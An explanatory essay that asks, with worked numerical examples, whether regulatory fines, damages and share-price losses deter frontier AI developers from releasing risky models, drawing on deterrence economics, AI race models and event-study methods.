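# Whether fines and market losses deter companies from releasing risky AI models

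## Kinds of penalty and what it means to deter

A penalty deters a company when the prospect of it changes what the company does. Governments fine polluters, price-fixers and makers of dangerous goods partly for this effect. Economists have argued about how strong the effect is since 1968, when Gary Becker modelled offenders as weighing their gains against the expected punishment. Investors and customers can also impose losses, by selling a company's shares or taking their business elsewhere when they learn of misconduct or harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, now risk both kinds of loss. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

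A developer with a newly trained model can release it immediately, release it some months later after more testing, restrict it (for example, by limiting it to chosen customers or switching off its riskier functions), or withhold it. A penalty can therefore deter a risky release without keeping the model off the market. The threat of a lawsuit might lead a developer to delay a release from March to June and improve the model's safeguards.

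A developer that waits gives up the difference in earnings between releasing on those two dates, which is much less than everything the model will ever earn but can still be a lot. OpenAI ended November 2026 with a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times. The story attributes much of the shortfall to a weak debut for the newest model, GPT-6.2. A company in that position loses a lot of revenue for each month it holds back a stronger model.

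### What a developer can lose

| Penalty | Who imposes it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | A regulator, or a court at a regulator's request | After an investigation and any appeals, often years after the release |
| Damages | A court, in favour of people or companies that sued | After judgment and any appeals |
| Settlement | The developer and its opponent agree on it | On the agreed date, usually before a trial ends |
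| Fall in share price | Investors in a listed company | Within minutes or days of the news |
| Fall in private valuation | Investors in an unlisted company | At the next funding round or private share sale |
| Lost customers | Subscribers and business clients | At once for monthly plans, at renewal for long contracts |
| Dearer capital | Lenders and buyers of new shares | At the next loan, bond or share issue |

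The legal penalty is the money a company pays because of a legal case: fines, damages, settlements and the cost of any clean-up a court orders. A pending case creates only a risk of a penalty. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported for CNN, in *OpenAI files for IPO*, that when OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in shootings and suicides. Such suits can end in damages, a settlement or no payment, and a developer weighing its next release has to guess the outcome. The expected penalty is the amount a company might owe multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted for delay.

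The market penalty is the fall in a company's value when misconduct or harm becomes known. It already includes the fines investors expect, so adding those fines to it would count them twice. Suppose a developer loses $10 billion of value on the day a harmful release comes to light, and investors expect $3 billion in fines and damages. The market penalty is $10 billion, which includes the $3 billion. The reputational loss is the other $7 billion, minus any part of the fall that corrects for false financial statements the company had published. The market penalty also includes the effects of lost customers and higher financing costs, which are much of the reason investors think the company is worth less.

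A higher cost of capital deserves more attention as a penalty than it usually gets, because frontier developers have promised to spend money they do not have. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It also has no rating from the main credit agencies, which may make its borrowing more expensive, as Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) noted. One extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year. Lenders could in principle charge that extra point to a company with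 a record of reckless releases. These figures do not show that any lender has done so, and OpenAI's lack of a credit rating is a separate matter.

### Specific and general deterrence

Specific deterrence means that a penalty makes the penalised company offend less afterwards. General deterrence means that other companies offend less because they saw one penalised, or know that it could happen to them.

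Specific deterrence, in which a fine discourages the company that paid it from reoffending, is not automatic. The company cannot recover the fine by behaving differently. If it acts only on expected profit, it has no reason to change course unless it has learned that the regulator will now watch more closely or that a second offence will bring a larger fine.

Researchers differ on where to draw the line between specific and general deterrence. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, reserves general deterrence for effects on plants other than the one the regulator acted against. A few of the researchers it covers also apply the term to a plant that cleans up because it expects to be next. The wider usage suits AI better because few developers have paid anything yet, so most of whatever deterrence exists must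 come from threats.

Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, in one of the studies that Shimshack reviews, followed 249 American power plants from 1996 to 2000, when plants faced federal lawsuits over old installations upgraded without modern pollution controls. Plants at high risk of being sued cut their emissions, but the lawsuits themselves had little further effect. The researchers inferred that companies had made their changes early to stay out of court. Comparing the sued plants' emissions before and after their lawsuits would therefore have missed this deterrent effect.

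Shimshack and Ward found a similar effect at 217 pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide rate of water-pollution violations by about two thirds in the following year, and nearly all of the reduction came from mills that the regulator had not fined.

News of a penalty seems to influence other companies mainly by reminding them to pay attention, which doesn't fit well with the idea that managers calculate the expected penalty for an offence. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 firms and found that 89% of respondents could recall a penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. The 63% is probably too high, because managers were describing their own good conduct. Managers often could not remember how large the penalty was, and few of those interviewed had acted to avoid that particular offence. Frontier developers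 are few and watch one another closely, which should help such news travel. But the effect depends on penalties being imposed, as a regulator regularly did on paper mills.

### Compensation, prices and orders

Damages can compensate victims without deterring the developer. An insurer might pay everyone harmed by a model in full, and the developer might not change its release plans at all. A fine paid to the treasury, by contrast, may deter a whole industry while the injured get nothing. A large settlement therefore shows that victims were paid, but not that the next release will be safer.

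A company can also treat a penalty as a fee. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which one pays for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which the law imposes for doing something forbidden, though the amount may be the same. If early release is worth $500 million to a developer and the expected penalty is $100 million, a developer that treats the penalty as a price will release the model and set the money aside. In the standard economic model, which *Certainty of Punishment* summarises in one line, companies reason this way and break rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

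A penalty that companies treat as a fee can still work. If the fee equals the full expected harm to everyone affected, a company will release a model only when the release is worth more to it than the harm it is expected to cause, and many economists would be content with that. The fee fails when it is lower than the expected harm, or when lawmakers meant to forbid the conduct but companies can pay to engage in it.

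Cooter's distinction also suggests why some penalties work better than their size would predict. With a sanction, the cost jumps as soon as conduct becomes forbidden, whereas a price rises gradually. Living Economics, a website that summarises the article, adds that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard may matter more than setting the exact sum. This is plausible for people but much less certain for companies that are racing one another and have legal departments to price the risk. It also requires a clear line between allowed and forbidden conduct, which the phrase "unreasonably risky model" does not yet provide.

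Fines and damages change what a release costs but leave the decision with the developer. A court order to withdraw a model, or a law that requires a licence before release, takes that decision away. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplies the standard legal terms for this distinction. Under a liability rule, anyone may cause a harm if they pay what a court says it was worth. Under a property rule, they need the other party's consent first, and a court will stop them if they go ahead without it. If a developer stops selling a model because it was ordered to, that is no evidence about what it would do if free to choose. Orders are also less effective for models that anyone can download, because an order to the developer does not reach the copies.

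### Why a punished company may not be a deterred one

A fine is evidence that deterrence failed, because the company broke the law despite the threat of a penalty. The company and its rivals may behave better afterward, but the size of the fine is not evidence that they do.

A fall in a company's value is even weaker evidence, since it may have nothing to do with the company's conduct. Early in October 2026, prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and the figure under discussion dropped to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The valuation fell by about $700 billion in roughly a month because of the company's finances and the general market. OpenAI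 cut the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion the same autumn, and Exame, relaying the Financial Times, attributes the cut to weak demand from investors. An observer could easily mistake either fall for a market penalty. Lost sales can mislead in the same way, since customers who were slow to pay for GPT-6.2 may not have thought much of it.

Even when investors mean a fall in share price as a judgment on a company's conduct, the fall deters risky releases only if it reaches the people who decide on releases and changes their decisions.

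Any collection of famous penalties will also make penalties look weaker than they are, because it consists of cases in which the threat did not work. Those cases left products, victims, lawsuits, fines and headlines, while a company that was deterred leaves almost no record, except perhaps the minutes of a meeting at which a lawyer advised waiting. But fear of punishment does not explain every cautious decision. Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, concluded that deterrence is real and important but cannot explain all the patterns in how companies treat the environment. When a developer delays a model, it is hard to tell from outside whether it fears a lawsuit, its staff are worried, or the model does not work yet.

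### Who owns the developers

Whether the market can punish a developer, and whether anyone can measure the punishment, depends on who owns the company. Ownership of the main American developers changed a good deal during 2026.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They later fell below the offer price but recovered to almost $121 on 3 December, which made the company worth about $1.6 trillion, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*.

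Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in February and listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the developer is no longer a separate company. Meta is also listed, as is Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three share prices reflect rockets, satellites or advertising as well as AI, so a scandal over one model may barely affect them.

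OpenAI is still private, so its value becomes visible mainly when it raises money. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but said that some of its plans, which it did not specify, were "likely easier as a private company" (Los Angeles Times, *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that by September Altman, the chief executive, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027. Until then, shares in its backers are a rough substitute for its own. Shares in the Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, fell sharply after the December report on OpenAI's missed revenue targets.

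Going public does not give ordinary shareholders enough votes to remove the management of Anthropic or SpaceX, even if they are angry. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. At SpaceX, Musk has roughly 85% of the votes, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).

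Market losses can make a company's founders poorer. The Anthropic founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 10% fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion on paper. Whether that would influence people who are already so rich depends on the people themselves and can't be determined from share prices.

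Even with the new listings, share-price reactions to news are hard to measure. An event study, the usual method for estimating how much of a share-price change is due to one piece of news, needs a run of ordinary trading days for comparison. In early December, Anthropic's shares had been trading for about two weeks, and their price had swung wildly.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging whether a penalty will change a release decision has four questions to answer, and it helps to take them in order.

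1. Is the penalty large enough? A company that calculates will ignore an expected penalty smaller than what it gains by releasing early. The ceiling that a law sets on fines settles little until one knows the chance of paying and the gain on the other side.
2. What does the market add? A modest fine can come with a large loss of business, or with none. The answer turns on who suffered the harm, because customers and investors have more reason to walk away when they are the victims themselves.
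3. Did conduct change? Size and market losses concern incentives. Only a comparison with what the company, or similar companies, would have done without the penalty can show that the incentives worked.
4. Does the answer hold for AI? Most of the evidence comes from factories, carmakers, and companies caught in fraud or bribery. Those industries had established regulators and a long record of penalties to study. Frontier developers have neither, and some of them are growing so fast that a fine fixed in one year's money may look trivial in the next.

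## How large a penalty must be to change a release decision

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on anything else. Under this assumption, a developer will release a model early if it expects to gain more from that than from releasing it later.

### Deriving the condition

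Let G be what the developer gains by releasing now instead of waiting, p the chance that it will pay a penalty for doing so, and F the size of the penalty. With probability 1 − p the developer keeps G and pays nothing. With probability p it keeps G and pays F. On average the early release is worth

(1 − p)G + p(G − F) = G − pF

more than waiting. The developer therefore waits if pF is larger than G.

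Penalties also arrive late. A dollar due in T years costs the company only 1/(1 + r)ᵀ dollars today, where r is the yearly return it can earn on the money in the meantime. The penalty deters when

pF / (1 + r)ᵀ > G, which is the same as F > G(1 + r)ᵀ / p.

Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns a company an extra $2 billion. That is not unrealistically high given OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, although revenue is not profit. Suppose also that the company has a 20% chance of paying a penalty, that it would pay after three years, and that the annual discount rate is 10%. Over three years, $2 billion grows to $2.66 billion, and dividing that by 0.2 gives a break-even penalty of $13.3 billion. A $10 billion fine would therefore leave the early release profitable on average.

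| Change to the example | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 billion |
| Early release earns $1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Early release earns $4 billion | $26.6 billion |
| Chance of paying is 50% | $5.3 billion |
| Chance of paying is 5% | $53.2 billion |
| Payment comes at once | $10.0 billion |
| Payment comes after six years | $17.7 billion |
| Discount rate is 5% | $11.6 billion |
| Discount rate is 20% | $17.3 billion |

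Delay has a smaller effect than the chance of paying. At a 10% discount rate, doubling the wait from three years to six raises the necessary fine by only a third. The chance of paying matters most because it can be very small, and halving it doubles the necessary fine. These effects multiply. With a $4 billion gain, a 5% chance of paying, a six-year wait and a 20% discount rate, the fine would have to exceed about $239 billion.

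The 20% in this formula must be the *extra* chance of a penalty that comes from releasing early. If the developer would still face a 15% chance of a penalty after three more months of testing, releasing early adds only five percentage points, and the fine must exceed about $53 billion to deter it. A law that exempted developers who had completed the tests from penalties would restore the full 20 points, which would deter early release as much as quadrupling the fine.

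The gain is also hard for outsiders to know, although in bribery cases researchers can estimate it from the contracts the bribes won. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the managers who approve a release may bear little of the company's loss.

A further assumption is that the developer cares only about averages. In Becker's model, someone who dislikes risk is deterred more by a percentage increase in the penalty than by the same percentage increase in the chance of paying it, and the opposite is true of someone who likes risk. He thought most criminals liked risk, because studies of seven American felonies usually found that the certainty of conviction deterred more than the severity of punishment. It is unclear which attitude frontier developers have, but investors who expect most of their investments to fail may readily tolerate a small chance of a ruinous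 fine.

### Charging for the harm instead

The condition above gives the penalty that stops a release. Because that penalty does not depend on how much damage the release would do, it can stop releases that are worth having.

Becker distinguished penalties meant to stop an offence altogether, which must exceed the offender's gain, from penalties meant to fit the crime, which equal the harm. He showed that if catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine for society would equal the harm done by one more offence, because it would stop only the offences that do more harm than good. If catching offenders is expensive, the fine should cover that expense too.

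A company that sometimes escapes liability will pay for less harm than it causes. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argued that courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. A company that pays for one accident in four should therefore pay four times the harm in that case.

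The probability in this rule is the chance of paying once harm has happened, which differs from Becker's p. Suppose an early release has a 25% chance of causing $4 billion of harm, and the developer has an 80% chance of having to pay if it does. Multiplying the two gives the 20% in the example. Polinsky and Shavell's rule sets damages at $4 billion divided by 0.8, or $5 billion, which becomes $6.7 billion with three years' interest. The developer expects to pay $1 billion in today's money, which equals the expected harm. It releases the model because it expects to earn $2 billion.

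On this reasoning, the developer made the right choice if the $2 billion is a real benefit and not just revenue taken from a rival. A legislator who wants no such releases would need a penalty of $13.3 billion, twice as much. If the harm were $20 billion, the rule would set the penalty at $25 billion before interest, and the developer would expect to pay $5 billion, so it would wait. The two aims therefore lead to different decisions only when the expected harm is smaller than the gain.

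When the harm exceeds the injurer's gain, a penalty based on the harm is also more likely to deter despite a court's mistakes. In a separate paper, Polinsky and Shavell considered a precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm. If the court bases the penalty on the injurer's saving but estimates it at $900, the injurer still gains $100 by skipping the precaution. If the court bases the penalty on the harm and underestimates it by the same 10%, the injurer owes $9,000, so taking the precaution is still much cheaper.

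Courts would find the rule difficult to apply because nobody observes how often a defendant would have escaped liability. The results may also strike people as unjust. A developer whose model causes a notorious accident is unlikely to escape liability, so the rule adds almost nothing to ordinary damages, however reckless the developer was. If a model helps swindlers defraud thousands of people, few of whom ever learn which model was involved, the rule requires a large multiple of ordinary damages even if the developer was only careless. American courts, by contrast, generally look for outrageous conduct before they award punitive damages.

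### Rivals

So far the developer has been deciding alone. A rival changes the size of G, and also changes what deterrence achieves.

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion by getting three months ahead of a rival but loses $3 billion by falling three months behind, because customers who leave are slow to return. If the rival will release early regardless, a government that threatens only this developer needs a fine above $20 billion to deter it. Even if the threat works, the public still gets a poorly tested model from the rival.

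If both companies face the threat of a fine, the amount needed depends on what each expects the other to do. A developer that expects its rival to wait would release only to gain a lead, so a fine above $13.3 billion deters it. Deterring one that expects its rival to release still takes $20 billion. With a fine of $16 billion, both might wait or both might release, and either outcome would be stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose a development speed at every moment, and they too might both hold back or both race. Racing remains stable in that model even when safety research advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development. Regulators who can persuade each company that the others will comply may therefore need smaller fines.

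*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraining one lab with restraining all of them. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers this hazard by at least 0.083, while three labs deciding jointly require a reduction of only 0.0025. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a reduction of 0.083 in the hazard lowers that chance by about two percentage points. About 0.075 of the 0.083 comes from the contest for the prize, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third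 of the danger it adds.

If only one of the three labs cuts its research to the level that is best for all three together, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under a rule that binds all three labs. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. The model doesn't include fines, but a fine that restrained only one lab would have the same problem.

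These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25%, the reduction a racing lab requires falls from 0.083 to 0.017. The ranking of a common rule above unilateral restraint is more believable than the exact figure of 27%.

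Gan's results are also relevant to penalties for neglecting safety. When he raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raced faster, and the risk of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%.

#### Sanctions inside a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled an AI development race in which competitors can punish one another. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit, or skips them and moves faster. Each round, two developers also split a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed. The race lasts about 100 rounds, and the winner receives 10,000 units, but a winner that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

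When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, developers choose safety without any sanctions if the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and they choose it. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better with safety, but they skip it because they are racing each other.

In this unusual sanction, a safe developer slows down an unsafe one, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to cooperate with it, and loses some speed itself. In the middle range, this reduced unsafe development even when the punisher lost as much speed as the offender. If the sanction stopped the offender entirely, safe development prevailed throughout that range.

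Taking money away worked much less well. Han and colleagues tried making unsafe developers lose all their earnings for the round if detected, and their results did not change. The prize for finishing the race was 10,000 units, compared with 4 units in each round, so only speed mattered. Fines tied to the revenue of a single product or quarter may also fail to deter a developer racing for a lasting lead, which may consider that revenue minor.

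Below the 33% threshold, strong sanctions also suppressed fast development that would have left the group better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards for safe developers did not have this side effect, but they were usually less effective in the middle range. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of these models, reports that unconditional sanctions can likewise reduce welfare in short races. But a disaster in Han and colleagues' model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, some of the fast development below 33% would no longer be beneficial, so sanctions would cause less over-regulation.

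*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar design, in which little of the temptation to act unsafely comes from current earnings. The safe choice moves a player forward one step and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also pays 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent does. Over five rounds that adds up to 7 units, while the player who is ahead at the end wins 100. The winner may suffer a setback, depending on how often it chose the unsafe option. A fine that removed the 7 units would not remove the incentive to race for the 100. The main finding, that falling behind drives unsafe development, fits the supposition above that falling behind can be a stronger motive than getting ahead.

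Other recent models focus on enforcement. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), developers that release unsafe systems receive a punishment of a fixed size, while users decide whether to adopt the systems and how often to check them. Strong punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate. The regulator is not a player in that game, so punishment does not depend on its decision to act. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), an unsafe developer loses money only if the regulator decides to act. This is more realistic, because p depends on a regulator's budget and willingness to go to court.

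#### Why shared ruin may not deter

Tan (2025) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a catastrophe that would also ruin the developer is not enough of a deterrent. In his model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. If the system is unsafe, both players lose the same amount, D, whichever of them deployed it. A player deciding whether to go first compares its payoff from leading with its payoff from following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so the loss cancels out and a larger D does not change the decision.

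D cancels out only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system when the player holds back. If waiting gave both sides time for more testing, it would reduce the expected loss, and D would matter again. Tan's argument is therefore most convincing late in a close race. Only the company that released the system pays a fine, so a fine does not cancel out and can still affect the decision.

### When the company cannot pay

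If a company is indifferent to risk, the deterrent effect of a fine depends only on the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the size of the fine, F. Becker pointed out that a government could then save money on police and courts by convicting very few offenders and imposing enormous fines on them. This approach stops working when the fine exceeds what the offender owns.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a company ignores the harm it could not pay for, so it takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity.

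Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm to society is $1 billion. A precaution costing $300 million would remove the risk entirely, leaving society $700 million better off. But the developer is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million, even if it is certain to be held liable. The precaution would leave the developer $200 million worse off, so it declines. Raising the fine to $5 trillion would not change its decision, because it still could not lose more than $100 billion.

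A developer worth more than $300 billion would take this precaution. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion on 3 December, well above that threshold, but it would not take a similar precaution that cost $3 billion and guarded against $10 trillion in harm. Much of Anthropic's value is also expected profit, which a catastrophe might wipe out before any court could claim it. Shareholders would lose that value with or without a court judgment, so they already have a reason to want the company to be careful, and the law adds little to it.

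A negligence rule can make a precaution worthwhile for a smaller company than strict liability can. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the $300 million precaution only halved the risk, society would still save $500 million. Under strict liability, a developer would have to be worth $600 billion for the precaution to pay for itself, because it would remain liable for the other half of the risk. Under negligence, $300 billion would be enough, because taking the precaution would end the developer's liability. Courts would first have to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

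John Coffee described the same limit for corporate crime in "*No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick*" (1981) and called it the deterrence trap. If a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, no fine will deter it unless the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. In the earlier example of a $2 billion gain and a three-year wait, no fine would deter a developer worth $100 billion if its chance of paying were below 2.7%. A low enough chance of detection creates the trap even without a catastrophe or a trillion-dollar claim.

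Coffee also worried that fines large enough to deter would fall on employees, creditors and customers, and that judges would therefore hesitate to impose them. He proposed an equity fine, in which the company issues new shares to a fund for victims. This kind of fine suits AI developers fairly well. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, for example, are less than a tenth of its market value, so a penalty in shares could be far larger than one in cash without closing the company, although it could not exceed the company's value.

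### Insurance, damages for smaller accidents, and deposits

Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy when a developer could not pay the damages itself. If the developer had to insure the whole $1 trillion, the premium would be at least $1 billion without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the developer would save money by spending $300 million on the precaution. A developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model, so the requirement would also work as a kind of licence.

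But no insurer could pay $1 trillion, so any real policy would have a limit. In the example, the developer stakes $100 billion of its own, so the policy would have to cover at least another $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. Insurers must also be able to see which precautions a developer takes. If they charge every developer the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions, because the developer no longer risks its own assets and earns no discount for being careful. Insurers learned to price car accidents from millions of claims, but they have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from. A single flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from many policyholders at once.

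In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a danger that could cause a catastrophe. These damages would cover the uninsurable risk that the developer took, since courts cannot collect after the catastrophe itself.

In the running example, the developer ignores $900 million of the expected harm. Suppose the release also has a 5% chance of causing a small accident from the same underlying fault. Punitive damages of $18 billion for that accident would add $900 million to the developer's expected costs. The developer already expected to lose $100 million, so it would now face the full $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can pay $18 billion, so the deterrence trap no longer applies and the developer buys the precaution.

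The proposal depends on smaller accidents of the same kind as the catastrophe being reasonably common. If the chance of such an accident were 0.5%, the damages would have to be $180 billion, again more than the company could pay. A danger that appears only in very capable models might not cause any smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree about such risks by factors of ten or more, and the damages would vary by the same factor. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $18 billion would be 1,800 times the compensation. The Court lets judges consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff.

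Weil's proposal could also lead a developer to prevent or conceal small, visible accidents if that is cheaper than removing the fault that causes them. The danger would then remain without the accidents that warn of it. For developers that already cause small harms regularly, the proposal is still the most promising liability option, because it makes them pay for a large risk while they still have money.

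Tan proposes collecting the money even earlier. Before release, a developer would place a deposit with an independent custodian, and it would forfeit the deposit if it released the system without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He calculated that the deposit must reach 2D, the combined loss to both players, and conceded that nobody could post that much. But in his equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while under his proposal it would lose the deposit for any uncertified release. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller. With a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, a $1 billion deposit would match the expected harm, and losing it would cost the developer more than the precaution. The scheme then depends on whether someone can reliably tell a safe system from a dangerous one when issuing certificates.

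### When a fine becomes a price

All of these calculations assume that a larger fine never makes an offence more common. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) reports a case in which introducing a fine made an offence more common.

"A Fine Is a Price" describes a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the parents who collected their children late. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose over the following weeks and settled at roughly twice their earlier level. The centres abolished the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed high. The four centres without a fine saw no comparable change.

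The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and the fine let them pay to be late. In Cooter's terms, they treated a sanction as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested another explanation. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child. When the penalty turned out to be 10 shekels, they learned that the centre would do nothing worse.

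Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Parents at the same centre see and copy one another, so the experiment compares ten groups rather than hundreds of independent people. The fine was also very small. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so paying the fine was a cheap way for parents running a little late to get extra child care. Gneezy and Rustichini did not test a fine of 200 shekels, and their results do not imply that parents would have ignored one.

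Becker did not object to calling a fine "the price of an offense", and cited a cartoon of a police car with a sign offering drivers any speed they could afford, at $5 per mile per hour over the limit. He thought a prison sentence was also a price, measured in months, and that the only question was whether the price was high enough.

The guilt explanation probably applies less to companies than to parents. A developer's lawyers estimate the cost of a violation whether or not a fine exists, and unlike a parent who arrives late, they don't have to face a teacher. Employees may still feel some guilt, and they can object to a release or resign over it, but managers might find it easier to overrule them once the company has set aside money for the fine. The other explanation applies more readily to developers, because they do not yet know how severely regulators and courts will treat a harmful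 release. If the first penalty is small, every developer will learn that the law is milder than it feared, and deterrence could weaken across the industry. The American paper mills, however, broke the rules less often after the regulator fined another mill, but they already knew the regulator's habits and took the fine as a sign that more would follow.

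## Measuring the market's penalty, with the Volkswagen emissions case

A court announces the size of a fine, but economists have to estimate the size of a market penalty. They use an event study, which compares how a share price moved after a piece of news with how it would probably have moved without it. The modern version of the method dates from two papers published in 1968 and 1969, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues.

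### How an event study works

1. Find the first trading day on which investors could act on the news, and call it day 0. If the news breaks on a Friday evening, day 0 is Monday.
2. Estimate the share's normal relation to the market over an earlier period, often about a year. A regression fits the line R = α + βM, where R is the share's daily return, M is the market's, α is the share's usual daily drift, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market.
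3. Subtract the predicted return from the actual one on each day around the news. The difference is the abnormal return, AR = R − (α + βM).
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a window of L days. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).
5. Compare the CAR with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If s is the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns in the earlier period, the test statistic is t = CAR / (s√L). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if t lies beyond ±1.96, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.
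6. Multiply the CAR by the company's market value just before the news to get a loss in money.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion admits that its model helped criminals empty bank accounts. Over the previous year its shares had an α of 0.1% a day, a β of 1.5 and an s of 2%.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0% | −2.9% | −6.9% | −4.0% |
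| 1 | +0.4% | +0.7% | −1.3% | −2.0% |
| 2 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −0.4% | +1.0% |
| Sum | −2.6% | −3.6% | −8.6% | −5.0% |

The share fell by 8.6%, but the market and the share's normal drift account for 3.6 points of that. The abnormal loss is 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion. Since s√L is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, t is −1.4, which is not significant. A share this volatile would move by 5% or more in three days about 15% of the time without any news. The loss would have to reach about $34 billion to be significant by the usual test. If s were 1%, as it might be for a steadier company, the same $25 billion loss would be clearly significant, with a t of −2.9.

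For a volatile company, the method can miss a market penalty of tens of billions of dollars, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't mean that investors didn't react.

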